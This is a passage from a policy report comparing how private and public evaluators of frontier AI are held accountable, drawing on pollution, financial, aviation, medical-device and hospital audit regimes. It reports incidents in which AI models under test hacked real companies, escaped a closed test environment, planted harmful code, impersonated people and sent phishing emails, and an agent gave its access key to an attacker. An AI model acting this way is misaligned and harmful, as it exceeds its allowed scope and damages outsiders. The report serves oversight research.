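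Some governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect auditors in their countries, even when those auditors' clients sold shares in the United States. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating their profits. These differences appeared only after the inspections began.

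Countries that blocked inspectors probably differed in other ways, but the timing makes it less likely that those differences explain the whole result. A greater weakness is that all three measures are indirect. An auditor who feared inspection might issue more warnings to be safe, some of them unnecessary.

In *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020) used the gradual introduction of the inspections to study their effect on investors. Share prices reacted more strongly to companies' profit announcements once public oversight began, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. This is evidence about credibility rather than audit quality, since investors could in principle trust an inspected auditor too much. Together, though, the two studies suggest that public inspection improved company audits even without a change in who paid.

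PCAOB inspectors mostly read the auditor's files to judge whether the auditor gathered enough evidence, and don't audit the company again. This is cheaper than back-checks like those in Gujarat, but an inspector who sees only the files can miss facts the auditor didn't record. The inspections began alongside the act's other changes, so researchers can isolate their effect only where the dates or countries differ.

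### Which results carry over to frontier AI?

The findings about clients who choose among competing auditors probably apply best to frontier AI. Garages became more lenient when drivers had more alternatives, and rating agencies became more lenient when issuers could turn to a third agency. Neither result depends on anything specific to cars or bonds. Frontier developers also choose among evaluators, and the field has recently grown, giving them more choice, which could make evaluators more lenient too.

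The evidence on payment alone is harder to apply. S&P's change in 1974 and the supply-chain audits both suggest that the payer matters, but the effects may not be the same size for frontier AI. AI evaluators also appear less corrupt than Gujarat's auditors were, since no public evidence suggests that they routinely invent results. If they are already mostly honest, a reform that cut false reports by 80 per cent in Gujarat would have much less to correct.

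Gujarat's auditors measured quantities with a legal limit. Two competent people who sample the same outlet within a few days should get similar readings. Evaluators of AI can come close to that consistency when they run a fixed set of questions on a model. In one respect, such a test is easier to repeat than a pollution reading, because the developer can keep an exact copy of the model. A factory's smoke changes from day to day, so a dishonest auditor can blame that variation when a back-check disagrees.

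But the results of many important evaluations depend on the tester's skill and effort. Suppose an evaluator gets a model to complete a cyberattack in 12 of 20 attempts, and a less skilled back-checker succeeds in only 3. The Gujarat formula rewards agreement with the back-check, so it would mark the better evaluator as inaccurate and reduce its pay. Evaluators would learn to avoid unusual methods, even though those methods may find the most dangerous abilities. It would be better to give the back-checker the evaluator's method and see whether they can reproduce the result. A separate back-checker, working without the method, could look for problems the evaluator missed.

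Judgements about a developer's conduct are even harder to repeat. An embedded evaluator may base a conclusion on interviews, internal messages and a meeting about whether to release a model. A second team could read the same messages, but the staff it interviewed would already know which questions to expect. PCAOB-style file inspections seem more suitable. An inspector could check whether the evaluator followed up on a contradictory document and whether the public report left out something in the evaluator's notes. This would expose careless or selective reporting more reliably than it would expose honest mistakes.

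Back-checks would be expensive. Repeating a random fifth of audits in full would add an average of $60,000 to $120,000 per audit, at the price Brundage and colleagues estimated for the most limited kind of audit, but large developers could easily afford that. Repeating only part of an audit, as the engineering colleges did, would cost less.

The shortage of qualified people may be a bigger obstacle than the money. In the Gujarat experiment, 42 audit firms took part in the first year and 34 in the second, and separate engineering colleges did the back-checks. Frontier AI has far fewer evaluators who can do the most demanding work, and some of them specialise. A random draw would remove the developer's influence, but it could result in a poor evaluation if, for example, it sent a biology specialist to investigate computer security. The draw would have to be limited to evaluators suited to the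 task.

Each new evaluator also has to learn how the developer's systems work, and a yearly draw would waste much of that effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complex fields where auditors need time to get to know the client. A three-year assignment, for example, would let an evaluator publish an adverse report in the first year without losing the next two years' work. It would also give the evaluator more time to become friendly with the developer's staff. The supply-chain study suggests that this is a drawback, since auditors who returned to a factory reported fewer violations.

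Even a randomly assigned evaluator would depend on the developer for access. Gujarat's factories knew in advance when auditors would come, so they could run their pollution-control equipment for the day. A developer could similarly prepare a model or documents before an evaluator arrived. Unannounced back-checks make such preparation less useful. For a public model, a back-checker could open an ordinary account and test whether the model's safeguards work as well as the evaluator reported. For an internal model, the back-checker would need a right of access that the developer couldn't withdraw.

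More candid reports would not necessarily make developers behave more safely. In Gujarat, most of the factories that slightly exceeded the limit faced only mild penalties, and they did not clean up. The worst polluters took the threat of losing their electricity seriously because the regulator had cut off factories often enough. An evaluator's report on a frontier model might still persuade customers to leave or embarrass the developer into fixing a flaw. If neither is likely, the developer could ignore even an accurate and damning report.

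## How does the accountability of private evaluators compare with public oversight?

Gujarat's regulator could withdraw an environmental auditor's certificate for a false report. Most evaluators of frontier AI have no such certificate, though some new laws would have states license them. If an evaluator wrongly cleared a dangerous model, the public might have no way to make the evaluator explain why.

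*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a "forum", the person or body that the actor answers to. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as damaging publicity, but they must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information.

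Openness alone therefore doesn't make an evaluator accountable. It could publish its methods, its donors' names and all its mistakes without anyone having the right to question it about them. Bovens, writing about public administration in Europe, identifies five main kinds of forum: politicians, voters and the media; courts; official auditors and inspectors; professional peers; and interest groups or the wider public. Two types of private evaluator and three public bodies compare as follows.

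| Evaluator | Who can question it | Who judges it | Possible consequences | Power to compel access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor-funded nonprofit | Its board and donors; tax and charity authorities | Board and donors on its work; authorities on its use of money | Lost donations; new management; loss of charitable status | None |
| Fee-paid company | Owners and clients | Clients, under the contract; courts if someone sues | Lost business; damages | None |
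| UK AI Security Institute | Ministers, parliamentary committees, the National Audit Office | Ministers and Parliament; courts if it acts unlawfully | Changes to its budget, leadership or remit; court orders | None |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | The Commerce Department and its inspector general; Congress | The department and Congress; courts in limited cases | Changes to its budget, leadership or remit | None |
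| European AI Office | The European Commission, the European Parliament, the EU's Court of Auditors and Ombudsman | The Commission and Parliament; EU courts | Annulled decisions; changes to its budget or leadership | Yes, backed by fines |

### Boards, clients and courts

American charities must file a yearly tax return that anyone can read, which is how CNBC learned what METR received in donations. Tax and charity officials check whether a charity spends its money on charitable purposes, but they wouldn't normally check whether METR had judged a model correctly. METR's board could, but the boards of American charities often choose their own new members, and a reader who spots a poor evaluation can't force a board to act.

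An evaluator that charges fees faces stricter accountability, because a client can refuse to pay for bad work or hire someone else. But the client is usually the developer being evaluated. A developer will complain if the evaluator reports a danger that doesn't exist, but has much less reason to complain if it misses a danger that nobody else has noticed. The evaluator is therefore largely unaccountable for missing dangers, which is the kind of error that matters most to the public.

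Lawsuits are unlikely to make private evaluators much more accountable. Someone harmed by a model that an evaluator had wrongly cleared would first have to persuade a court that the evaluator owed them a duty of care, even though they had no contract with it and may never have read its report. Suing a public evaluator could be just as hard. American law, for example, broadly protects federal agencies from claims over decisions that involve policy judgement.

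Conflict-of-interest rules differ more sharply. Private evaluators write their own and can change them, as METR did when it stopped accepting gifts from developers' employees. An American federal official who works on a matter affecting their own shares can be committing a crime, with exceptions for small holdings. These rules cover financial conflicts much better than shared background. The UK institute recruited some of its early leaders from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, for the same reason that private evaluators recruit there.

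Members of the public can also request documents from all three public bodies under freedom-of-information laws, but private evaluators have no duty to answer such requests. METR's confidentiality policy sorts information, including information about its funding and its relationships with AI companies, into six levels, from public to internally siloed. Under the policy, staff should not comment on developers based on non-public information.

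Freedom-of-information laws exempt trade secrets and national security information, so a request for test results on an unreleased model would probably fail even at a public body. Requests for budgets, contracts and meeting records are more likely to succeed, and these could show, for example, how often a developer's lobbyists met the officials who test its models.

Legislators sometimes question private evaluators too. On 30 September 2026 METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate about the Hugging Face attack and wider patterns in incidents involving AI agents. But he was there to help senators scrutinise AI companies, not to defend METR's own conduct. When legislators question officials about a public evaluator, they can then change its budget or legal powers.

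Court review protects developers more than the public. The UK institute and CAISI do not license or ban models, so a court would find little to overturn in their reports. The European AI Office makes legally binding decisions, and a developer can ask the EU's courts to annul them or reduce a fine. A citizen who thought the office had been too lenient would struggle to get a hearing, because people challenging a decision addressed to someone else generally have to show that it concerns them directly and individually.

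The AI Office is also the only one of the five that can compel access. Since August 2026 the Commission, acting through the office, has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models in the EU and to evaluate the models itself, if necessary by examining source code. It can fine a company that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, which would give a private evaluator access that the developer couldn't refuse without risking a fine. It is too early to know how firmly the office will use this power.

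### The AI Evaluator Forum's standard

Doctors and engineers also answer to their own professions. Bovens explains that professional bodies set binding codes for their members and enforce them through peer review and disciplinary tribunals. The closest equivalent for AI evaluators is the AI Evaluator Forum. In *AI Evaluator Forum*, the invitation to the forum's launch in San Diego, Transluce promised "a new standard for independent evaluations". This standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for third-party evaluations on the evaluator's independence, its access and what it discloses.

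The AEF-1 standard is useful even without enforcement. A small evaluator negotiating with a large developer can point to it and say that its peers insist on the same terms. Readers can also compare a published evaluation with the standard.

The Forum is a voluntary network with no legal authority. If a member broke AEF-1, the Forum could criticise it publicly or expel it, but could not fine it or stop it from working. A medical tribunal can end a doctor's career because the law forbids practising without a licence. No equivalent law stops a developer from hiring an evaluator that the Forum has expelled, and a developer that wanted a lenient report might prefer such an evaluator.

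The members would also be judging organisations they know well, because they work in the same small field and sometimes for the same developers. They might go easy on a friend, or be hard on a competitor for commercial reasons. Established professions have this problem too, but they have thousands of members and can usually find judges who have never met the accused.

Part of the difficulty is that a standard for evaluators does not bind developers, who may cause the breach themselves. If a developer cuts the testing period or withholds a model, the evaluator can decline the work or admit that its evaluation falls short.

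### The tests with Irregular

In the spring of 2026, Irregular was testing the hacking abilities of several developers' models against invented companies. The test machines should have had no connection to the internet, but some did, and a few models attacked real companies. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google were involved.

Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May. In one case, an invented company had the same name as a real one, and Gemini guessed the password to the real company's service. In the other two, it used login details it found in public online repositories. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports Google's statement that the model stopped each time after identifying the company as real. The same article links Irregular to the Hugging Face attack, but The Record treats that attack as a separate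 incident, in which OpenAI's models broke out of a closed test environment.

The developers explained the fault differently. A Meta spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (quoted in Willison, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026). Anthropic described a misunderstanding with its testing partner (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). Irregular admitted in a blog post that internet access had been "unintentionally made available", CyberScoop reported. Google's head of security engineering said the events showed how important it was to train models to act responsibly, which moves attention from the test environment to the model.

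Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. When several people or organisations contribute to a failure, outsiders struggle to tell whom to hold responsible. Each explanation could be partly right. Irregular ran the environment. But according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's summary of Anthropic's findings, the instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where they could look. A developer that checked the set-up itself might have caught the error. Anthropic's earliest case dated from April, and neither company knew of the fault until extra monitoring revealed it.

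Irregular was accountable to its clients, the AI developers. It told them about the problem in late July, a spokesperson confirmed in The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. Each developer then decided what to tell the public. Anthropic disclosed the problem on 30 July, after finding six affected test runs among the 141,006 it reviewed. Meta followed on 5 August. Google confirmed its breaches only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them. Google said it had informed the three companies and the authorities, and that public disclosure wasn't necessary because the models had done no damage. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, noted that the public learned of a single problem in stages.

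Irregular could have assembled a full account much sooner, since it was the only organisation that had dealt with all four developers. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* pointed out that Irregular's website listed Google as a customer when only the other three developers had disclosed incidents. Irregular declined to say whether there had been more. It later published what it called key findings, but according to The Record, these contained nothing new and did not include the total number of incidents. Irregular told Semafor that there were no "current open issues" (*Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers*, 2026). If its contracts resembled the ones OpenAI has published, they may have prevented it from saying more.

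By Bovens's definition, Irregular was therefore accountable to four paying clients and hardly to anyone else. The clients could question it and drop it. The hacked companies might be able to sue, and reporters could embarrass it, but neither could make it publish a complete account. Political pressure fell mainly on the developers. Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, demanded that Anthropic and OpenAI pause development.

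A public evaluator had a comparable incident. The UK institute gave models internet access for an evaluation, and according to The Record, Anthropic's Mythos 5 slipped harmful code into a real software project, posed online as fictitious people and targeted real developers with phishing emails. But the institute reported the incident itself, and Parliament can call its officials and the responsible minister to explain why the test allowed this. Nobody had a similar right to call Irregular's managers to explain the whole of that company's incident.

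### METR's security incidents

On 31 August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents at the organization. The first began in March, when a METR researcher ran AI agents on a personal rented server, using an app written largely by AI. A flaw silently disabled the app's login requirement, leaving the system open to the internet for several days. An attacker asked one of the agents for the key that METR used to access public models, and the agent gave it.

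The attacker then used the key for three weeks and consumed credits worth about $600,000. METR failed to notice partly because its own tests use models so heavily, and partly because the developer had provided the credits for free, so METR received no bill. The key also had no spending limit. METR bans money from developers but makes an exception for free access, which in this case removed an ordinary financial control.

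In May, attackers probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into revealing their passwords. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database of unpublished evaluation results, including some sensitive data from non-public models. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw, and METR paid them a reward. METR believes no attacker read the data. It admits that it took the vulnerable service offline when it learned of the attack, then restored it a few days later without noticing the flaw.

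METR told the developer concerned that the key had been stolen and kept it informed. Calif, a security firm, checked METR's findings and made its own assessment. METR revoked all of the researcher's access, hired a head of security and introduced reviews for software that staff want to put online. Several AI companies saw the public post before it appeared, and METR made minor wording changes at their request.

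This is a much fuller account than Irregular's, and METR volunteered details that make it look careless. But METR chose what to disclose and published it five months after the key was stolen. It also chose and paid the firm that confirmed its findings, as developers do with their auditors. METR says it has security tests and audits at least once a year, but no public authority sets their scope or reads the results.

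METR's partner companies could have imposed the heaviest penalty, which was cutting off its access to their models. That would have been a reasonable response to a serious leak. But because the companies held this power, METR answered for its mistakes mainly to companies it evaluates, and a company that wanted to exclude METR for its criticism could have used such a leak as a credible excuse.

### The limits of public bodies

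Public evaluators answer to forums that private ones lack, but this doesn't mean they can test models adequately. The UK institute and CAISI test models because developers agree to it. A parliamentary committee can ask why the institute didn't examine the final version of a model, but the answer may be that the developer didn't provide it in time, as happened with GPT-5.5. A public body that depends on developers' goodwill also has the same reason for caution as METR.

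Evaluators' budgets vary widely. The UK government put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became the institute in 2023, and by 2025 the institute had about £66 million a year. The US Congress allowed up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in 2024. Donors committed seven times that amount to METR in six months of 2026. In 2024, the European Commission planned an AI Office of about 140 people, but many of those posts were for work other than testing models, such as supporting AI research and innovation.

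Public-sector pay makes it hard to spend even these budgets well. The UK institute has advertised research posts at £65,000 to £145,000 a year, which is generous for the British civil service but far below what leading AI companies offer. Most American federal salaries can't exceed roughly $195,000. METR also struggles to compete with AI companies for staff, but its board can raise salaries without a legislature's approval. Public bodies can offer other benefits, such as access to classified information about threats, and some researchers will accept lower pay for public service. They may not stay long, though, and an AI developer would be an obvious next employer.

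Governments also set their evaluators' priorities. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would concentrate on crime and national security, not on bias or freedom of speech. The Trump administration renamed the American institute CAISI a few months later. In a statement on international work, CAISI (2026) described its measurement work as in close concert with industry and said it would "advocate for U.S. interests". That task might make it awkward for CAISI to publish an alarming report on an American company's leading product.

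Political direction also has a benefit, because voters can hold a government responsible for its AI policy only if the government controls the bodies that carry it out. An evaluator that ministers can't redirect is more independent but less politically accountable, and no arrangement can maximize both. Courts and central banks deal with this by having their task fixed in law and their leaders made hard to dismiss. The UK institute has no such protection. It is part of a government department, and a minister could rewrite its priorities without a vote in Parliament.

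Public bodies can be secretive as well. The UK institute publishes some evaluations and shares other findings only with the developer. Officials have good reasons to withhold instructions for defeating a model's safeguards. But a government seeking investment from AI companies might also prefer not to publicise a failure, and outsiders can't easily tell the two motives apart.

International cooperation hasn't settled who should oversee evaluators. The UK, the US and the EU belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators that began as a network of AI safety institutes and now concentrates on the science of measurement. Its advice to evaluators, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), calls third-party evaluators crucial to "trusted adoption of advanced AI". Shared methods would make it easier to recognise poor work,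 but no one is obliged to follow a best-practice document.

### Dividing the work

Governments could keep some kinds of audit for themselves and leave the rest to private firms. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine existing audit regimes, eight American and one European, to work out how to divide them. The regimes covered aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, financial securities and large online platforms, as well as cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors.

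For each regime, the researchers rated conditions such as the potential harm to outsiders, the uncertainty of the risks, the cost of checking a company's claims and the sensitivity of the information. They estimated some conditions roughly, using the length of the relevant technical standards and the share still being written to measure uncertainty, and the number of Google News results to measure public concern. They then compared these ratings with how much of the auditing public bodies did.

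Public bodies did more of the auditing where the stakes and uncertainty were high and a few companies dominated the industry. In aviation, officials help to write the tests, gather evidence and judge it. There are too many radio devices for a government agency to test each one, so private auditors gather and judge the evidence, and officials supervise the auditors.

Stein and colleagues propose dividing frontier AI audits along similar lines:

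- Public bodies, or experts they appoint, would carry out tests for critical risks that need sensitive information or access to a model's internal workings.
- Private auditors would review companies' governance and most of their security, and run standard benchmarks that need only a user's access.
- Public bodies would accredit the private auditors, set quality standards and impose consequences for poor work.

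The first item fits the danger in tests like Irregular's, where an outside firm handles unreleased models that can attack real companies, though the UK institute's incident is a reason not to expect too much from it. The proposal for governance is more doubtful. Stein and colleagues would leave governance audits to a private market, partly because other industries already have mature methods for them. In frontier AI, however, checking whether managers followed their own release procedure requires confidential records and a willingness to accuse a client of breaking its word. A private auditor has most reason to be lenient under those conditions, so the quality of public supervision would matter a great deal.

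The study describes how governments divide the work today and doesn't measure whether the division produces good audits. An industry may have private auditors because they work well, or because it lobbied successfully against public ones. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that politics and history shaped these regimes and that they haven't shown cause and effect, which would be hard to do with only nine cases.

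The study's own ratings also leave the position of frontier AI uncertain. On a scale from 1 to 3, averaged over all the conditions, company accounts and radio devices scored 1.43, aviation 2.43 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66. Advanced AI scored between 1.7 and 2.86, depending on how dangerous and concentrated the industry becomes. At the bottom of that range it would resemble financial securities, where private firms do most of the auditing, and at the top it would exceed every industry in the study. The case for public testing therefore depends on a separate judgement about the risks of AI.

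Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction the size of the US would need hundreds of public staff to audit AI if the risks are high. They scaled the size of public audit teams in the other industries to AI revenue in the US, then about $25 billion a year. The results, which they call rough approximations, range from 100–200 people on the medical-device model to 1,250–2,000 on the nuclear one.

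Even the low end would be hard to meet, since Brundage and colleagues guess that nonprofit and government evaluators together have only a few hundred full-time staff. A government that hired hundreds quickly would have to take many of them from the private evaluators it meant to supervise, but if it hired only a few, it would have to rely on the private auditors' own account of their work.

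## What happened where private bodies certified on the state's behalf?

Governments that can't hire enough inspectors sometimes authorize a private body to decide on their behalf whether a product or firm meets legal requirements. This is called delegated certification. The private body's approval can allow an airline to fly a new aircraft or a hospital to bill the government for treating patients.

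Four long-running schemes show how private certification can fail and how it can work. In all four, the party seeking approval paid for it and, before the reforms, could also choose the certifier.

| Scheme | Certifier | Chosen and paid by | Supervised by | Main reform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, US | Boeing employees acting for the regulator | Boeing | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | The FAA approves each employee (2020 law) |
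| Medical devices, EU | Mostly private "notified bodies" | The manufacturer | National authorities | Stricter vetting of certifiers; unannounced visits (2017 regulation) |
| Hospitals, US | Private accreditors | The hospital | Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) | Limits on selling advice to accredited hospitals (2026 rule) |
| Buildings, England | Private inspectors, or the local council | The developer | An industry body designated by ministers, for private inspectors | A public regulator takes over tall residential buildings (2022 law) |

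### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The FAA must certify every new aircraft design, but it lets manufacturers do much of the checking. Boeing selected and paid the employees, known as authorised representatives, who acted for the FAA at the company. This gave the FAA help from engineers who knew the aircraft far better than its own staff could. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported that people and companies outside the FAA carried out more than 90 per cent of its certification activities.

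Two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that automatically pushed the nose down, and the pilots could not recover. Democratic congressional staff investigated for 18 months and published their findings in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). They documented four occasions on which Boeing's representatives had failed to represent the FAA's interests:

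- In 2013 a representative agreed to a plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might have meant more certification work and pilot training.
- Four representatives knew that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator. Federal guidance assumes a response within four seconds. The investigators found no evidence that any of the four told the FAA.
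- In 2016 a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data, both of which contributed to the crashes. The FAA did not hear of them.
- A representative knew that Boeing was delivering aircraft with a sensor warning that didn't work, and did not inform the FAA.

Boeing's own expert had therefore identified the central danger two years before the first crash. Delegation had put a capable person in a position to spot it, but the warning stayed inside the company. When Boeing surveyed the representatives in 2016, 39 per cent of those who replied said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Representatives who offended Boeing could have damaged their careers, whereas an outside auditor who offends a client may lose a contract.

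The FAA also supervised Boeing poorly. In March 2016 Boeing redesigned MCAS to give it more control over the aircraft at low speed. Hours later Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. FAA managers had overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour on other safety questions. In a draft internal survey, 43 per cent of the FAA safety staff who responded thought the agency delegated too much to industry.

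Some of the representatives' failures did not break the rules, and both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with them. Good Morning America reported that the FAA's head told Congress the system was not broken but conceded that it could improve. If the rules allow a certifier to withhold a danger it knows about, enforcing them more strictly won't make it disclose that danger.

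Later in September 2020 the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) took up a bipartisan reform bill. In December Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each person who acts for it inside a company. The act also bars managers from interfering with these employees, requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, and protects whistleblowers.

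But Boeing still pays its representatives. In 2024 an expert panel created by the act found that Boeing's reorganisation of their unit had reduced, but not eliminated, the opportunities for retaliation against them. By then the FAA had taken back the final safety check on each new 737 MAX. In September 2025 it began letting Boeing do the check again, in alternate weeks.

### Breast implants and notified bodies

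In the European Union, the manufacturer of a higher-risk medical device normally needs a certificate from a notified body before selling it. National authorities designate and monitor notified bodies, most of which are private companies. A manufacturer can hire one in any member state.

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel it had declared. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified PIP's quality controls since 1997. It made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all announced, and PIP hid the industrial silicone before inspectors came. TÜV Rheinland did not examine PIP's business records or have the implants tested. French regulators uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported unusually frequent ruptures. By then, several hundred thousand women worldwide had received PIP implants. In 2013,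 a French court sentenced the company's founder to four years in prison.

TÜV Rheinland argued that PIP had deceived it too and that the law didn't require it to test the gel. In 2017, in a case brought by a German patient, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps if they saw evidence that a device might not comply. Germany's highest civil court then dismissed the patient's claim. In France, where thousands of women sued, courts reached conflicting judgments until a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

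For most of this time, a certifier could not have known whether it would have to pay for a missed fraud. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gave it little reason to check more carefully, particularly since the 2021 judgment came 11 years after the discovery.

A certifier paid by the government could have missed the same fraud if it had announced its visits and looked only at the documents PIP showed it, so the PIP case doesn't show that TÜV Rheinland was lenient in order to keep a client. But there was separate evidence that manufacturers could shop around for a certifier. In 2012 reporters from the BMJ and the Daily Telegraph posed as the makers of a hip implant with a dangerous design and found a certifier prepared to approve it.

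The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices addressed both weaknesses. Experts from the European Commission and other member states now help to vet each notified body. These bodies must visit manufacturers without warning at least once every five years and test samples. They must also demand stronger clinical evidence and rotate their staff, but manufacturers still choose and pay the bodies that certify them.

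The tighter rules created a shortage of certifiers. Around 80 notified bodies had worked under the old law, but only about 20 had qualified under the new one when it took effect in May 2021. Certification often took more than a year, and some manufacturers withdrew older products. In 2023 the EU postponed the deadlines for existing devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk. The delay kept useful devices available, but it also left many on the market with certificates issued under the old system, which had failed to detect PIP's fraud.

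### Private and public hospital inspectors

American hospitals allow a more direct test of delegation, because public and private inspectors do the same job. To take part in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, a hospital must satisfy either a state agency or a private accreditor approved by CMS, which runs the programme. About three-quarters of hospitals choose and pay an accreditor. The largest accreditor, the Joint Commission, has more than 80 per cent of the market.

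*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies had inspected, using records of about 4.2 million admissions for 15 common medical conditions and six types of surgery. The study compared hospitals within the same region and adjusted for factors such as patients' age and other illnesses, and hospitals' size and teaching status.

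| Outcome | Accredited hospitals | State-inspected hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical patients | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgical patients | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical patients | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgical patients | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Only the differences in medical readmissions and patients' ratings were statistically significant. If the type of inspector made no difference, a gap in medical deaths at least this large would occur by chance about 3 per cent of the time (P = 0.03). Researchers often accept P values below 0.05, but Lam and colleagues tested four main outcomes, which made a false positive more likely, so they divided that threshold by four and required P to be below 0.0125.

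*Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus* (2019) disputes this reading. The column, which presents the Joint Commission's side in the Bulletin of the American College of Surgeons, calculates that the differences would mean 12,000 fewer deaths and 24,000 fewer readmissions among the roughly 3 million medical patients. This assumes accreditation caused the whole difference, which an observational study can't establish.

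The column's better point is that the two groups of hospitals differed. Of the state-inspected hospitals, 93 per cent had fewer than 100 beds and none was a major teaching hospital. Large teaching hospitals treat the sickest patients, and the billing records did not show how ill each patient was. This could have made accredited hospitals look worse than they were. Of the six operations, small hospitals also perform few besides hip replacements, so the surgical result is weak evidence about the others.

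However, the two groups overlapped, because 1,216 accredited hospitals also had fewer than 100 beds. A bias in the other direction was also possible, since Lam and colleagues expected better-funded hospitals to seek accreditation, which would make accreditors look more effective than they were. The study can't show which bias was larger.

Lam and colleagues conclude that private accreditation, which hospitals pay extra for, was not associated with lower mortality. Every hospital in the study had either a private or a public inspector, so the result also suggests that private inspectors paid by hospitals did about as well as public ones, judging by patient outcomes.

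Research on accreditation in general is fairly favourable. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, found that 15 studies showed positive effects on patients' outcomes, five showed no positive effect and none showed a negative effect overall. Only the Joint Commission's scheme and a Danish one were linked to lower mortality. Several of the studies compared hospitals that met the standards well with hospitals that met them poorly. Such comparisons show that meeting the standards is related to good care, but not whether a private inspector applies them as strictly as a public one.

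*Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures* (Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues, 2011) found that accredited hospitals followed recommended treatments slightly more often than unaccredited ones, according to Lam and colleagues' summary. Some of the study's researchers worked for the Joint Commission, whose inspectors already emphasised many such measures.

Inspections may affect care only briefly. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) covers 1,984 hospitals from three weeks before a Joint Commission visit to three weeks after it. Mortality was lower among patients admitted during the week of the visit and then returned to its earlier level, as Lam and colleagues report. Hospital staff apparently took more care while inspectors were watching.

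### What the accreditors missed

CMS has also checked the accreditors' work directly. State inspectors revisited a sample of accredited providers and looked for serious deficiencies that the accreditor had not reported. CMS's *Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs) and Preventing AO Conflicts of Interest* (2026) reports that, in the 2019 financial year, inspectors found at least one such deficiency in 42 per cent of the hospitals they checked, 34 per cent of the outpatient surgery centres and 8 per cent of the home health agencies.

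These figures resemble the results of Gujarat's back-checks but are harder to interpret, because a single missed deficiency counts against the whole inspection and a hospital's condition can change between visits. Two competent inspectors may also disagree about how serious a problem is. Still, accreditation was clearly poor evidence that a public inspector would find nothing seriously wrong.

Patients may have done equally well under both systems because the missed deficiencies rarely affected survival within 30 days. Lam and colleagues also suggest that lawsuits, insurers and competition put pressure on all hospitals to provide good care. If so, accreditors had outside help that an evaluator of an unreleased AI model would mostly lack.

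CMS suspended these repeat inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic and had not resumed them by June 2026. It has been testing an alternative since 2018, in which state inspectors accompany the accreditor's team. This takes less of hospitals' time, but accreditors may work more carefully than usual when state inspectors are present.

Some accreditors also sold advice, including practice inspections, to the hospitals they inspected. An accreditor could then overlook problems to make its advice seem effective, or exaggerate them to sell more of it. When CMS asked for comments in 2018, about half of the 128 responses denied there was a conflict of interest, and most of those came from accreditors and hospitals that used such services. CMS had also found inspectors from two accreditors working for facilities they were inspecting.

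America's Essential Hospitals, a hospital association, reports that CMS was also concerned about accreditors giving advance notice of visits. Other facilities had kept their accreditation after Medicare expelled them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CMS tightens oversight of accreditation organizations, limits fee-based consulting*.

In June 2026, CMS (2026) announced that accreditors will no longer be allowed to run practice inspections before a hospital's first accreditation or in the 12 months before a renewal. They will also have to give their inspectors the same CMS training that state inspectors get, and inspect hospitals without notice. The rule takes effect in June 2027, almost ten years after the Wall Street Journal article that led CMS to investigate. Hospitals will still choose and pay their accreditors.

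### Grenfell Tower

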